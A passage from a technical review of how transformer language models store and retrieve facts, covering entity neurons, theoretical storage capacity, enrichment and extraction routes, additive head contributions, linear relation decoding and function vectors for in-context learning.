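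Multiplying that neuron's activation by −3 reduced a normalized measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. By the study's criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had an effect specific to their entity. However, reversing a neuron's output is a harsher intervention than removing it, because the reversed output works against recall of the entity. Recall might therefore fail even if the model could do without the neuron.

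Yona and colleagues also replaced names with the placeholder "X", gave the placeholder an average entity vector, and switched on a single neuron for the named entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, this put the first token of a correct answer among the top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a neuron for a different entity. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, so 63.3% may be an overestimate. The effects were weaker in the other model families.

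These results don't necessarily conflict with the athlete study. A single early neuron could identify Obama, and many later neurons could then look up different facts about him. The entities were also much more famous than most of the 1,500 athletes, and a model may give a neuron to Obama but not to an obscure baseball player. (Whether neurons are the right unit for this kind of analysis is a separate question.)

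### How many facts can the weights hold?

Theorists approach storage from the other direction, by designing weights that hold a given set of facts. In the simplest case, one matrix stores $N$ pairs, each with an input $x$ and its own answer $f(x)$:

$$W = \sum_x e_x^{\top} u_{f(x)}$$

When the model multiplies the embedding of $x$ by this matrix, the score of a token $y$ is

$$e_x W \cdot u_y = \sum_{x'} (e_x \cdot e_{x'})\,(u_{f(x')} \cdot u_y).$$

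For the right answer, the term with $x' = x$ equals 1 if all the vectors have length 1. The other terms are interference. If the embeddings are random, two of them typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so most terms are around $1/d$ in size with random signs, and $N$ of them add up to roughly $\sqrt{N}/d$. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, the interference is about 0.1, so the right answer stands out. If all the embeddings were at right angles, there would be no interference, but only 1,000 inputs would fit. Nichani and colleagues prove that with random embeddings, the matrix can store a number of facts proportional to $d^2$, its number of entries, apart from logarithmic factors.

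They prove a similar result for an MLP with $m$ neurons, which can store roughly $md$ facts. The nonlinearity can raise the overlap between two inputs to a higher power. Cubing, for example, shrinks an overlap of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves a perfect match at 1. Adding neurons can therefore increase the MLP's capacity without widening the residual stream.

In the attention-only construction, the OV circuits store the facts. In the MLP version, the OV circuits only copy the "France" and "capital" vectors, and the MLP maps their sum to "Paris". Since either the OV circuits or the MLP can store the fact, we can't tell from a model's correct answer which of its layers does.

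Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, give an MLP construction simple enough to check by hand. It has a neuron for every pair of subject and answer, including wrong pairs such as France and Berlin. The neuron's key is the subject's vector plus the vectors of any relations that link the two, and its value is the answer. (Two further sets of neurons recover the subject or the relation when it is the missing part.)

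When the input is "France" plus "capital", the France–Paris neuron matches both parts, for a dot product of 2. "Berlin" gets 1 from the France–Berlin neuron, which matches only the country, and 1 from the Germany–Berlin neuron, which matches only "capital". If the neurons were linear, "Paris" and "Berlin" would tie at 2. Huang and colleagues square each dot product, which gives "Paris" 4 points and "Berlin" $1 + 1 = 2$. The construction is wasteful because its embeddings are all orthogonal and it needs neurons for every possible pair. Nearly orthogonal embeddings would allow a much smaller MLP.

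A model needs a minimum number of parameters to store arbitrary facts. If each of a million inputs can have any of 50,000 answers, specifying all of the answers takes about 15.6 million bits, or 7.8 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. In general, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to $|K| \log |V|$, where $|K|$ is the number of inputs and $|V|$ is the number of possible answers. Facts that follow a regular pattern can take fewer parameters.

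In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built MLPs that match this growth rate for some embeddings. An encoder maps each input to a short code for its answer, and a linear decoder expands the code into a full vector. These MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the construction by Nichani and colleagues, and their size grew with the number of facts at the same rate as in trained MLPs. The required size also depended strongly on how easy the answer vectors were to tell apart.

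Dugan and colleagues then put their MLPs into one-layer transformers. When they replaced the entire MLP with one built for different facts, the model gave the new answers, and its loss on unrelated tokens rose by only about 3%. But the MLPs that stored the most facts were harder for the rest of the transformer to use.

Suitable weights may also exist without training finding them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the first few steps of training on a simpler task, in which the model has to find a marked token and output its partner. For short sequences, training could come close to the best possible capacity without extra examples. Longer sequences required either more examples or a larger model, because the irrelevant tokens interfered with learning. Tightly packed embeddings save parameters but make the task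 harder to learn.

### Facts stored in the embeddings

In all of these constructions, the embedding of "France" is an arbitrary label, and the facts about France are in the OV or MLP weights. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the embeddings can hold the facts instead, so the MLP only has to select the fact needed to complete the prompt.

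Their task has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation pairs the subjects with answers at random. Different relations can share answers, unlike in the task used by Nichani and colleagues. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task with an embedding dimension of

$$d = 6R \log_2 N + 1$$

and an MLP whose width is proportional to $R \log N$. With 16 relations, going from 4,096 to 8,192 subjects adds only 96 dimensions. The MLP in the proof has three layers instead of the usual two.

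The construction gives each answer a code made of 1s and −1s. A subject's embedding is a stack of $R$ such codes, one for each relation, so the embedding of "France" might contain the codes for "Paris", "French" and "euro" in separate blocks. A relation's embedding contains only its number $j$. Attention adds the two embeddings together, and the MLP computes

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{R} \Big( \text{ReLU}(v_\ell - 2|j - \ell|) - \text{ReLU}(-v_\ell - 2|j - \ell|) \Big)$$

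for each digit of the code, where $v_\ell$ is the digit in block $\ell$. In the block that the prompt asks for, $\ell = j$ and nothing is subtracted. A digit of 1 gives $1 - 0 = 1$, and a digit of −1 gives $0 - 1 = -1$, so the code passes through unchanged. In every other block, the MLP subtracts at least 2, which makes both terms zero. Nothing in this calculation refers to France or Paris, so the same MLP works for any set of facts. (The proof also has a version in which attention heads do the selecting and there is no MLP.)

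The total number of parameters is about the same as before, because each of the $N$ subjects needs its own long embedding. The facts now take up space in the embedding table, where the model looks up one row at a time.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects to see whether training produces such a solution. In half of the models, they fixed the input embeddings at random values, so that only the other weights could learn the facts.

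| | Trained embeddings | Fixed random embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions needed to learn 16 relations | 128 | 512 |
| Reading a subject's attributes from its embedding with a linear map | Nearly perfect | At chance |
| Errors that name another attribute of the same subject (at 55% to 59% accuracy) | 84% | 39% |

The required dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were trained, as the theorem predicts, and much faster when they were fixed. The errors also fit the theory. When the embeddings are too small, the blocks have to share dimensions, and the MLP often selects the wrong attribute of the right subject. Random errors would fall on the right subject only 0.37% of the time.

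In the most direct test, the researchers generated new random facts, calculated subject embeddings that encoded them, and left all other weights, including the MLP's, unchanged. The model got a substantial share of the new facts right. An MLP that had memorized the old answers would have scored near chance, as it did in the models trained with fixed embeddings. Dugan and colleagues, by contrast, changed the facts by changing the MLP. Both mechanisms work in small transformers, and which one a model learns depends partly on whether its embeddings can change during training.

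The evidence from real language models is less clear. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five of them, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, to predict the answer's unembedding vector from the vector at the subject. For three of the models, they repeated the test on Wikipedia facts that each model knew. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right token first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The attributes are therefore partly readable at the subject's position before the model selects one. But they were much easier to read in the middle and upper layers than in the input embeddings, so something in these models must add them along the way.

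"Michael Jordan" is two tokens, so the embedding table has no row for him and earlier layers have to assemble his vector. Their MLPs could well act as an associative memory. If they look up his attributes and add all of them to the residual stream, a later layer can select "basketball" as the geometric account describes. I would not read the probe results as evidence against key-value memories, because the two accounts may describe different layers of the same model.

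One could test whether a particular layer selects attributes or stores facts about particular people by giving it a subject vector that encodes an invented combination of attributes, such as being born in Peru, speaking Finnish and playing baseball. If the layer only selects, it should pass on "Finnish" when the prompt is about language and "baseball" when it is about sport, although the model never saw such a person in training. If the layer stores facts about particular people, it should have nothing to retrieve. The test needs a reliable way to write attributes into the vector without disturbing the rest of its contents, which is much harder in a large model than in one with a single layer. So far, Ravfogel and colleagues have shown selection causally only in their small models.

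## By what route does one stored fact reach the output?

By the middle layers, the vector at "Merkel" holds far more than a name, and an attention head has to move some of this information to "is". The head could extract "German" from the "Merkel" vector and move that. Or it could move Merkel's identity, which an MLP layer at "is" would then turn into "German". Researchers have found evidence for both routes.

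### Extracting the answer from the subject

The standard account comes from the 2023 study of GPT-2 xl and GPT-J by Geva and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs at the last token of the subject add many of the subject's attributes to the vector there. This is called subject enrichment.
2. Information about the relation, such as "mother tongue", reaches the last position of the prompt.
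3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position extract the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's vector.

To find out when information moves, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions, a method called attention knockout. They replaced the score between two positions with $-\infty$ before the softmax, which set the attention weight $a_{ij}$ to 0 in every head of the layer. Because information can get around a block by moving one layer earlier, they blocked 9 neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 xl and 5 in GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model already completed correctly.

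In the middle and upper layers, blocking attention from the last position to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, but in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position before the subject does, whichever comes first in the prompt.

Part of the drop is unrelated to factual recall, because these models do worse whenever the last position can't attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. When the first token stayed visible, blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. Among the subject's tokens, the last one mattered most. If GPT-2 xl could still attend to that token, its prediction usually didn't change.

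Knockout shows only when information moves. To see what information the subject's vector contains, the researchers multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 xl, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the 50 tokens that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose to almost 50% in the upper layers. When they used the average of the subject's raw token embeddings instead, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 xl and 11.5% in GPT-J.

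Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token reduced the share in layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. The measure is rough, since a word can occur in an article about someone without being one of their attributes, but the difference between MLPs and attention is large.

Enrichment often has to cover many attributes. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the name comes before the relation, so the vector at "Merkel" can't depend on the relation. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first, so the early layers could in principle use it when enriching the name.

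For the third step, the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring token in an attention layer's output at the last position was the model's final answer. The table gives the share of prompts for which this happened in at least one layer.

| | GPT-2 xl | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention layers, with attention to the subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| MLP layers | 31.3% | 41.0% |

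In GPT-2 xl, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than copy that vector's top token. They also depended on enrichment, since giving the attention layers a subject vector from an early layer made extraction up to 50% less frequent.

Some heads could also have supplied the fact themselves. In 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2 xl and 39% in GPT-J, a head's OV circuit mapped one of the subject's raw tokens to the answer, for example "iPod" to "Apple". It is therefore hard to say whether the knowledge in these cases came from the early MLPs, the head or both.

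*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) supports the enrichment step in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using the Merkel prompt as its main example. The researchers copied the subject's vector from one layer into all later layers at the same position, so the later layers could add nothing to it. For most facts, the model still answered correctly when they froze the vector in the early-to-middle layers. Enrichment took several layers, often not adjacent ones, and most facts had a backup path. The subject's vector is ready for use by that point, but the experiment doesn't show how the model uses it. An MLP at "is" could use a frozen "Merkel" vector just as well as an extracting head could.

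### Computing the answer at the last position

In many models, the subject becomes the top prediction before the answer does, which we would have no reason to expect if attention heads delivered the finished answer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave models one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they multiplied the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, the top token was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on.

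They compare this to calling a function in a program. The model first sets up the argument, "Poland", and an MLP layer then applies something like "get the capital of". They saw the same pattern in models from 124 million to 176 billion parameters, and it seemed clearer in the larger ones.

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the MLP's output would also produce the capitals of other countries. They saved the vector that MLP layer 19 had added on the Poland prompt and ran GPT-2 medium on a meaningless repeating pattern, "table mug free China table mug free", which leads the model to predict "China". When they replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all the countries they tried, the correct capital rose on average from about 10th place to 3rd, and it came first 21.3% of the time. In about 37% of cases, the vector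 had no real effect.

The same vector works after both Poland and China, so it can't contain the fact that distinguishes them. Suppose $o$ is the saved vector and $x$ is the rest of the final vector. Leaving out normalization, the difference between the logits of the two capitals is

$$(x + o)\cdot(u_{\text{Beijing}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}) = x\cdot(u_{\text{Beijing}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}) + o\cdot(u_{\text{Beijing}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}).$$

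The last term is the same for every country. If the model answers "Beijing" after China and "Warsaw" after Poland, the difference has to come from $x$, which includes the vector for the country and whatever the attention layers add. The MLP's contribution amounts to "name a capital". This produces the right capital because the vector for "China" is already more similar to "Beijing" than to other capitals.

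Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, identified the components involved when GPT-2 small recalls a country's capital. Two heads, in layers 9 and 10, attended mostly to the country's name and copied it to the last position. The capital became more probable than the country only after the MLP in layer 10.

The MLP's output had almost no overlap with the unembedding vector of either word, so someone looking only at its top tokens would have missed its role. Lv and colleagues approximated the output as a weighted sum of the vectors already in the layer plus a constant vector. Within the plane spanned by the two words' unembedding vectors, the constant pointed almost exactly from the country toward the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 is a perfect match). For the MLP's full output, the similarity was only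 0.361, so the close alignment depends on the approximation. GPT-2 small was also bad at the task, giving the right capital an average probability of only 5.53%, partly because the final layer lowered the scores of confident answers.

The evidence is better that large models need their upper MLP layers to produce words that aren't in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues removed MLP layers from the top down and compared two nearly identical tasks. In one, the answer was a color word from the prompt. In the other, it was the same word capitalized, a form the prompt didn't contain. After they removed 24 MLP layers from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 17% on the first task and by 73%, to 1%, on the second. They removed each layer at every token position, so the experiment can't show that the important computation happened at the last position.

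### Both routes at once

The two routes are compatible, and a single head can take part in both. The layer-9 head in GPT-2 small copied "France" to the last position, and its OV circuit also mapped countries to their capitals, so it delivered both the subject and part of the answer.

Recent evidence from larger models also suggests that the routes work in parallel. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied facts that change over time. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should lead to "Real Madrid", but with 2020 it should lead to "Juventus". They blocked attention to the year in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Preventing the subject's tokens from attending to the year did the most damage in the early-to-middle layers, while preventing the last position from attending to it did damage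 from the middle layers on.

Niwa and colleagues also replaced the subject's vector in a 2020 run with the one from a 2010 run. This raised the logit of the 2010 team, lowered that of the 2020 team and hardly changed the scores of the player's other teams. A general "2010" vector estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. So by the middle layers, the vector at "Ronaldo" was already specific to Ronaldo in 2010, and heads at the last position could read the team from it. The last position also attended directly to the year, and upper MLP layers there turned this signal into a preference for the right team. The model used both routes on most prompts. Their contributions added up, and the balance between them depended on the relation. Because the experiments traced the path of the year, not of the subject, they are only indirect evidence about a fact like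 Merkel's mother tongue.

### Adding up the votes

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) explains how a model can produce the right answer even if none of its components identifies that answer on its own. They studied Pythia 2.8B on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each attention head's contribution to a token's logit into a part from the subject's positions and a part from the relation's positions.

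An attention head counts as a subject head if, on average, over ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer comes from the subject as from the relation. It counts as a relation head if the ratio is reversed, and as a mixed head otherwise.

Subject heads raise the scores of attributes of the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome", almost regardless of the question. Even on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball". Relation heads raise many countries, and much the same ones for any subject. Mixed heads do some of each. The MLP layers at the last position also raise many countries without favoring the right one.

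The following table shows how this works, with invented numbers of logits.

| Word | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | **9** |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| basketball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subject heads alone would rank "Rome" highest, and the relation heads alone would rank "Spain" highest. "Italy" ranks highest overall because it is the only word that fits both the subject and the relation. Its logit is 3 higher than that of "Spain", which makes it about 20 times as probable.

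This is the same arithmetic as in the attention-only construction by Nichani and colleagues. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a slightly different version also works in a one-layer model, where one head raises every attribute of the right type and another filters out those that don't belong to the subject.

The additive account helps explain the vector that turned "China" into "Beijing", which in effect promoted all capitals. It fits less well with the third step of the standard account, in which the last position uses the relation to look up one attribute. If subject heads deliver "basketball" when the question is about a country, this lookup is not very selective. But the relation can influence which heads attend to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues saw this for some subject heads, and in the newer models studied by Niwa and colleagues, changing the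 relation redistributed attention to the subject among the heads far more than changing the year did. Models probably use attention to narrow down the attributes and addition to select among those that remain.

Individual attention heads seem to do a larger share of the work for some questions than for others. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated its features are in individual heads.

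Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten dataset and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

Their account would explain the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Enriching A and extracting B from it is a one-way process, so training on "A is B" doesn't create the weights needed to enrich B and extract A.

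### Relations as linear maps

Between the subject's vector and the answer lie many layers with nonlinear functions. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a much simpler formula could replace them. If $s$ is the subject's vector and $c_r$ is a context that expresses the relation $r$, they approximate the model's calculation as

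$$F(s, c_r) \approx W_r\, s + b_r.$$

Each relation has its own matrix $W_r$ and vector $b_r$, which are the same for every subject. One pair would turn "France" into "Paris" and "Japan" into "Tokyo", and another would turn the same countries into their languages. The matrix is an average of Jacobians over several example subjects. A Jacobian records how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly.

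Since $b_r$ doesn't depend on the subject, it can raise the scores of all capitals, but only $W_r\, s$ can favor the right one. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for relations between forms of a word, this subject-dependent term alone did nearly as well as the full formula.

Hernandez and colleagues predicted the internal vector that leads to the answer, which is an easier target than the unembedding vector that Ravfogel and colleagues used. The probes from Ravfogel and colleagues worked best about 50% to 80% of the way through the network.

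One would expect attention heads to decode linearly, since their output is linear once the attention pattern is fixed. Chughtai and colleagues found that the OV circuits of single subject heads work as linear decoders, including one in layer 22 that picks out basketball but no other sport. But an MLP at the last position could also act almost linearly on the subjects tested, so a good linear fit between input and output doesn't show which route a model uses.

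### Differences between model families

Most of the early evidence came from GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model could complete.

The first test added noise to the subject's embedding so that the model lost the answer. It then restored the original output of one attention or MLP layer at the subject's last token and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers helped most. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect, which was concentrated in a single layer in the smaller models. A DeepSeek model built on Llama behaved like Llama, so the pattern seems to depend on the base model and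 not on DeepSeek's later training.

A second test suggested the opposite. The researchers restored the subject's whole vector but kept one layer in its noisy state, either the attention layer or the MLP layer where the effect had been most concentrated in each model. The table shows how much this reduced the recovery.

| Model | Attention layer | MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 31% | 70% |
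| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen depended on its MLPs as much as Llama did. Choe and colleagues suspect that the test underestimates attention, because information can take another path when one attention layer fails. In a third test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Blocking early attention now reduced this number substantially in most Qwen models, but also in Llama 3.2 3B, so the results do not divide cleanly by model family.

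Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers, but the test results could have another explanation. If early attention doesn't bring "Angela" to "Merkel", the MLPs that follow can't look up the right person, even if they hold all the facts about her. The single neurons that Yona and colleagues found for people and places were in the early MLP layers of Qwen2.5-7B, which also suggests that those layers matter. It's safer to conclude that early attention is more important for recall in Qwen models than in GPT-2 xl, for reasons that are still unclear.

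### Questions with several right answers

To name three cities in China, a model has to recall several answers and avoid repeating itself. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) found that at every step, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B first raise the scores of all the answers, including those already given, and then lower the scores of the old ones.

The researchers asked about cities in a country, songs by an artist and films with an actor, and kept the cases where the model got all three answers right. They split the attention layers' output by source token, much as Chughtai and colleagues did. For the MLPs, they blocked attention from the last position to certain tokens and measured how the MLPs' contributions to the logits changed.

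In the middle layers, attention mostly copied the subject, such as "China", to the last position. From the middle layers on, the MLPs at that position raised the logits of all three answers, but by less when the position couldn't attend to the subject. If the model had already answered "Beijing", attention to that word lowered its logit from about layer 28, and the MLPs strengthened the effect. The model also lowered the subject's logit, since "China" isn't a Chinese city. The MLPs also used earlier answers such as "Beijing" to raise the logits of new ones such as "Shanghai".

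This fairly strongly supports the idea that newer models compute answers at the last position. The MLPs' contribution to the right answers in these models depended on the subject, so they did more than raise every word of the right type. However, attention heads also raised the answers directly, most clearly for cities and much less for songs and films, so the route may depend on the relation.

Yan and Jia point out a problem that affects all of these studies. When an MLP at the last position raises the logit for "Shanghai", the logits don't show whether the MLP is retrieving the city from its own weights or amplifying a weak signal that a head has already extracted from "China".

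### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

A prompt can also supply an answer that conflicts with the stored one. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 and Pythia models prompts that first stated something false, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired each country with every wrong capital, producing 62,992 prompts.

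The models were more likely to answer with the correct capital, such as Warsaw, if the country was common in the training data. They were less likely to repeat a false answer if that city was common, so they repeated an obscure capital such as Palikir more often than Beijing. Larger models relied more on memory, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

To see where the two answers compete, Yu and colleagues calculated how much each head raised "London" relative to "Warsaw". Some heads consistently favored the answer in the prompt, and others favored the remembered one. In Pythia 1.4B, the team chose one head of each type and multiplied its output by a constant. The most effective change was to multiply the output of a memory head in layer 15 by −0.7, which made it lower "Warsaw" instead of raising it.

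| Pythia 1.4B | Answer from the prompt | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26% | 43% |
| Memory head reversed | 86% | 4% |

The remaining answers named neither city. Reversing the head also removed the effect of how common the country was. Steering the model toward its memory was harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%, possibly because the MLP layers must also contribute.

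In the additive account, the model gives whichever answer collects more logits, the remembered one or the one in the prompt, so reversing one head's large contribution can change the result. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to a dataset with many other kinds of facts, both kinds of answer became less frequent, which suggests that the head isn't a general switch between memory and context. The tokens that its OV circuit promoted most were largely geographic, so it probably recalls facts about places and has no role in recalling, for instance, who developed a computer chip.

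## How does the model produce an unstated antonym, translation or other related word?

A capable model continues "hot : cold, big :" with "small". As in the Merkel example, the answer isn't in the prompt, but here the relation isn't stated either. The model has to infer from "hot : cold" that the task is to give the opposite, then apply that to "big". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the task from the prompt without any change to its weights.

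### Turning examples into a vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model condenses the examples into a single vector. A typical prompt was "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which should lead to "Yellow". The obvious place to look for the task is the residual stream at the last arrow, but the vector there may also contain information about corn. The researchers therefore separated the task from the word:

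1. They replaced "Corn" with a dummy word, "Plum", ran the model and saved the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer.
2. They ran the model on "Corn →" alone, without any examples.
3. In the same middle layer, they replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one and let the remaining layers run.

If the model now answers "Yellow", the task must have come from the saved vector, because nothing else in the second run specifies it. Across 18 tasks, seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples when given the saved vector. Without it, they kept only 10% to 20%.

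The vector also overrode examples of a different task. When the prompt showed past-tense verbs and the researchers inserted a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified the attention heads that carry the task from the examples to the last position. For each task $t$, they calculated the average output $\bar{a}_h^t$ of every head $h$ at the last position. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. In each run they set one head's output to its average and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer $y$:

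$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head } h \text{ set to } \bar{a}_h^t) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

A few heads had large effects on many tasks, and they mostly attended to the answers in the examples, such as "cold". The sum of their average outputs is the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^t$$

For GPT-J, the set $A$ contained 10 of the model's 448 heads. The researchers added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French.

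| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only words the model got right when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector recovers.

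The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed sentences of the form "The word 'x', means" with the antonym 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without it. With the vector for French, it continued "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

Neither study explains how the model builds the vector from the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples.

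### What the vector contains

Like the vector that turned "China" into "Beijing", the antonym vector is the same for every word. But that vector only had to raise the scores of all capitals, and antonyms can't work this way. Suppose the function vector adds a constant vector $v$ to the final vectors $x_{\text{hot}}$ and $x_{\text{cold}}$ that the model computes for the two words. To answer "cold" to "hot" and "hot" to "cold", the model needs

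$$(x_{\text{hot}} + v)\cdot(u_{\text{cold}} - u_{\text{hot}}) > 0, \qquad (x_{\text{cold}} + v)\cdot(u_{\text{hot}} - u_{\text{cold}}) > 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities makes $v$ cancel out:

$$(x_{\text{hot}} - x_{\text{cold}})\cdot(u_{\text{cold}} - u_{\text{hot}}) > 0$$

The final vector for "hot" would have to favor "cold" more than the final vector for "cold" does, even without $v$. If each vector mainly represents its own word, this is false, so the later layers must respond nonlinearly to the combination of the word and the function vector. This fits the experiments, since the vectors had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, where few layers remain to act on them. The vector might change where heads attend, so that a head whose OV table maps words to their antonyms reads the word "big".

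Todd and colleagues also multiplied the function vectors by the unembedding matrix. The top tokens for the antonym vector included "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", and those for the capital vector included "Moscow" and "Bangkok". The top tokens for the French vector were meaningless fragments, although the vector did make the model translate into French.

The top tokens decoded from a function vector are a poor guide to what it does. When the researchers constructed new vectors that matched only the scores of the original's top 100 tokens, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) reports that in newer models, even vectors with over 90% accuracy had incoherent top tokens.

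Some of the vectors can be added and subtracted. Given a list of countries, the task "name the capital of the last one" combines choosing an item with transforming it. Todd and colleagues constructed a vector for it from three simpler tasks:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{copy last}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{copy first}}$$

In GPT-J, this sum reached 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from examples of the combined task and 32% for prompting with the examples themselves. The same arithmetic failed for antonyms, where the sum reached 7% and prompting with examples reached 25%.

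### How general the vectors are

If a function vector represents "opposite" in general, it should work for any phrasing of the prompt. Nadaf tested this on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 12 tasks with eight phrasings each. These vectors were differences between average activations with and without examples, not sums of head outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, using a vector on a different phrasing lowered scores by less than 10 percentage points for antonyms, plurals and past tenses, but by almost 18 points for translation into Spanish.

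However, this test is easy because every phrasing named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vector only had to strengthen a relation that the prompt already stated. Vectors also worked best on tasks that a model could already do fairly well without them, as we would expect if they trigger an existing ability. Accuracy at naming a word's category was about 9% in Llama 3.1 8B and 90% in Gemma 2 9B.

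*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) changed the format of the examples more drastically, using pairs of English words, pairs in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts.

The researchers also looked for heads whose outputs were similar across prompts with the same relation, even when the format differed. They call the sum of these outputs a concept vector. In all four models they tested, none of the top five heads for concept vectors were among the top five for function vectors.

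To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonym pairs with English–French translations and ended with "salty". The model favored the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They then added an antonym vector. The table shows which token's probability rose the most and by how many percentage points.

| Examples used to extract the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
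|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French word pairs | "su", as in "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

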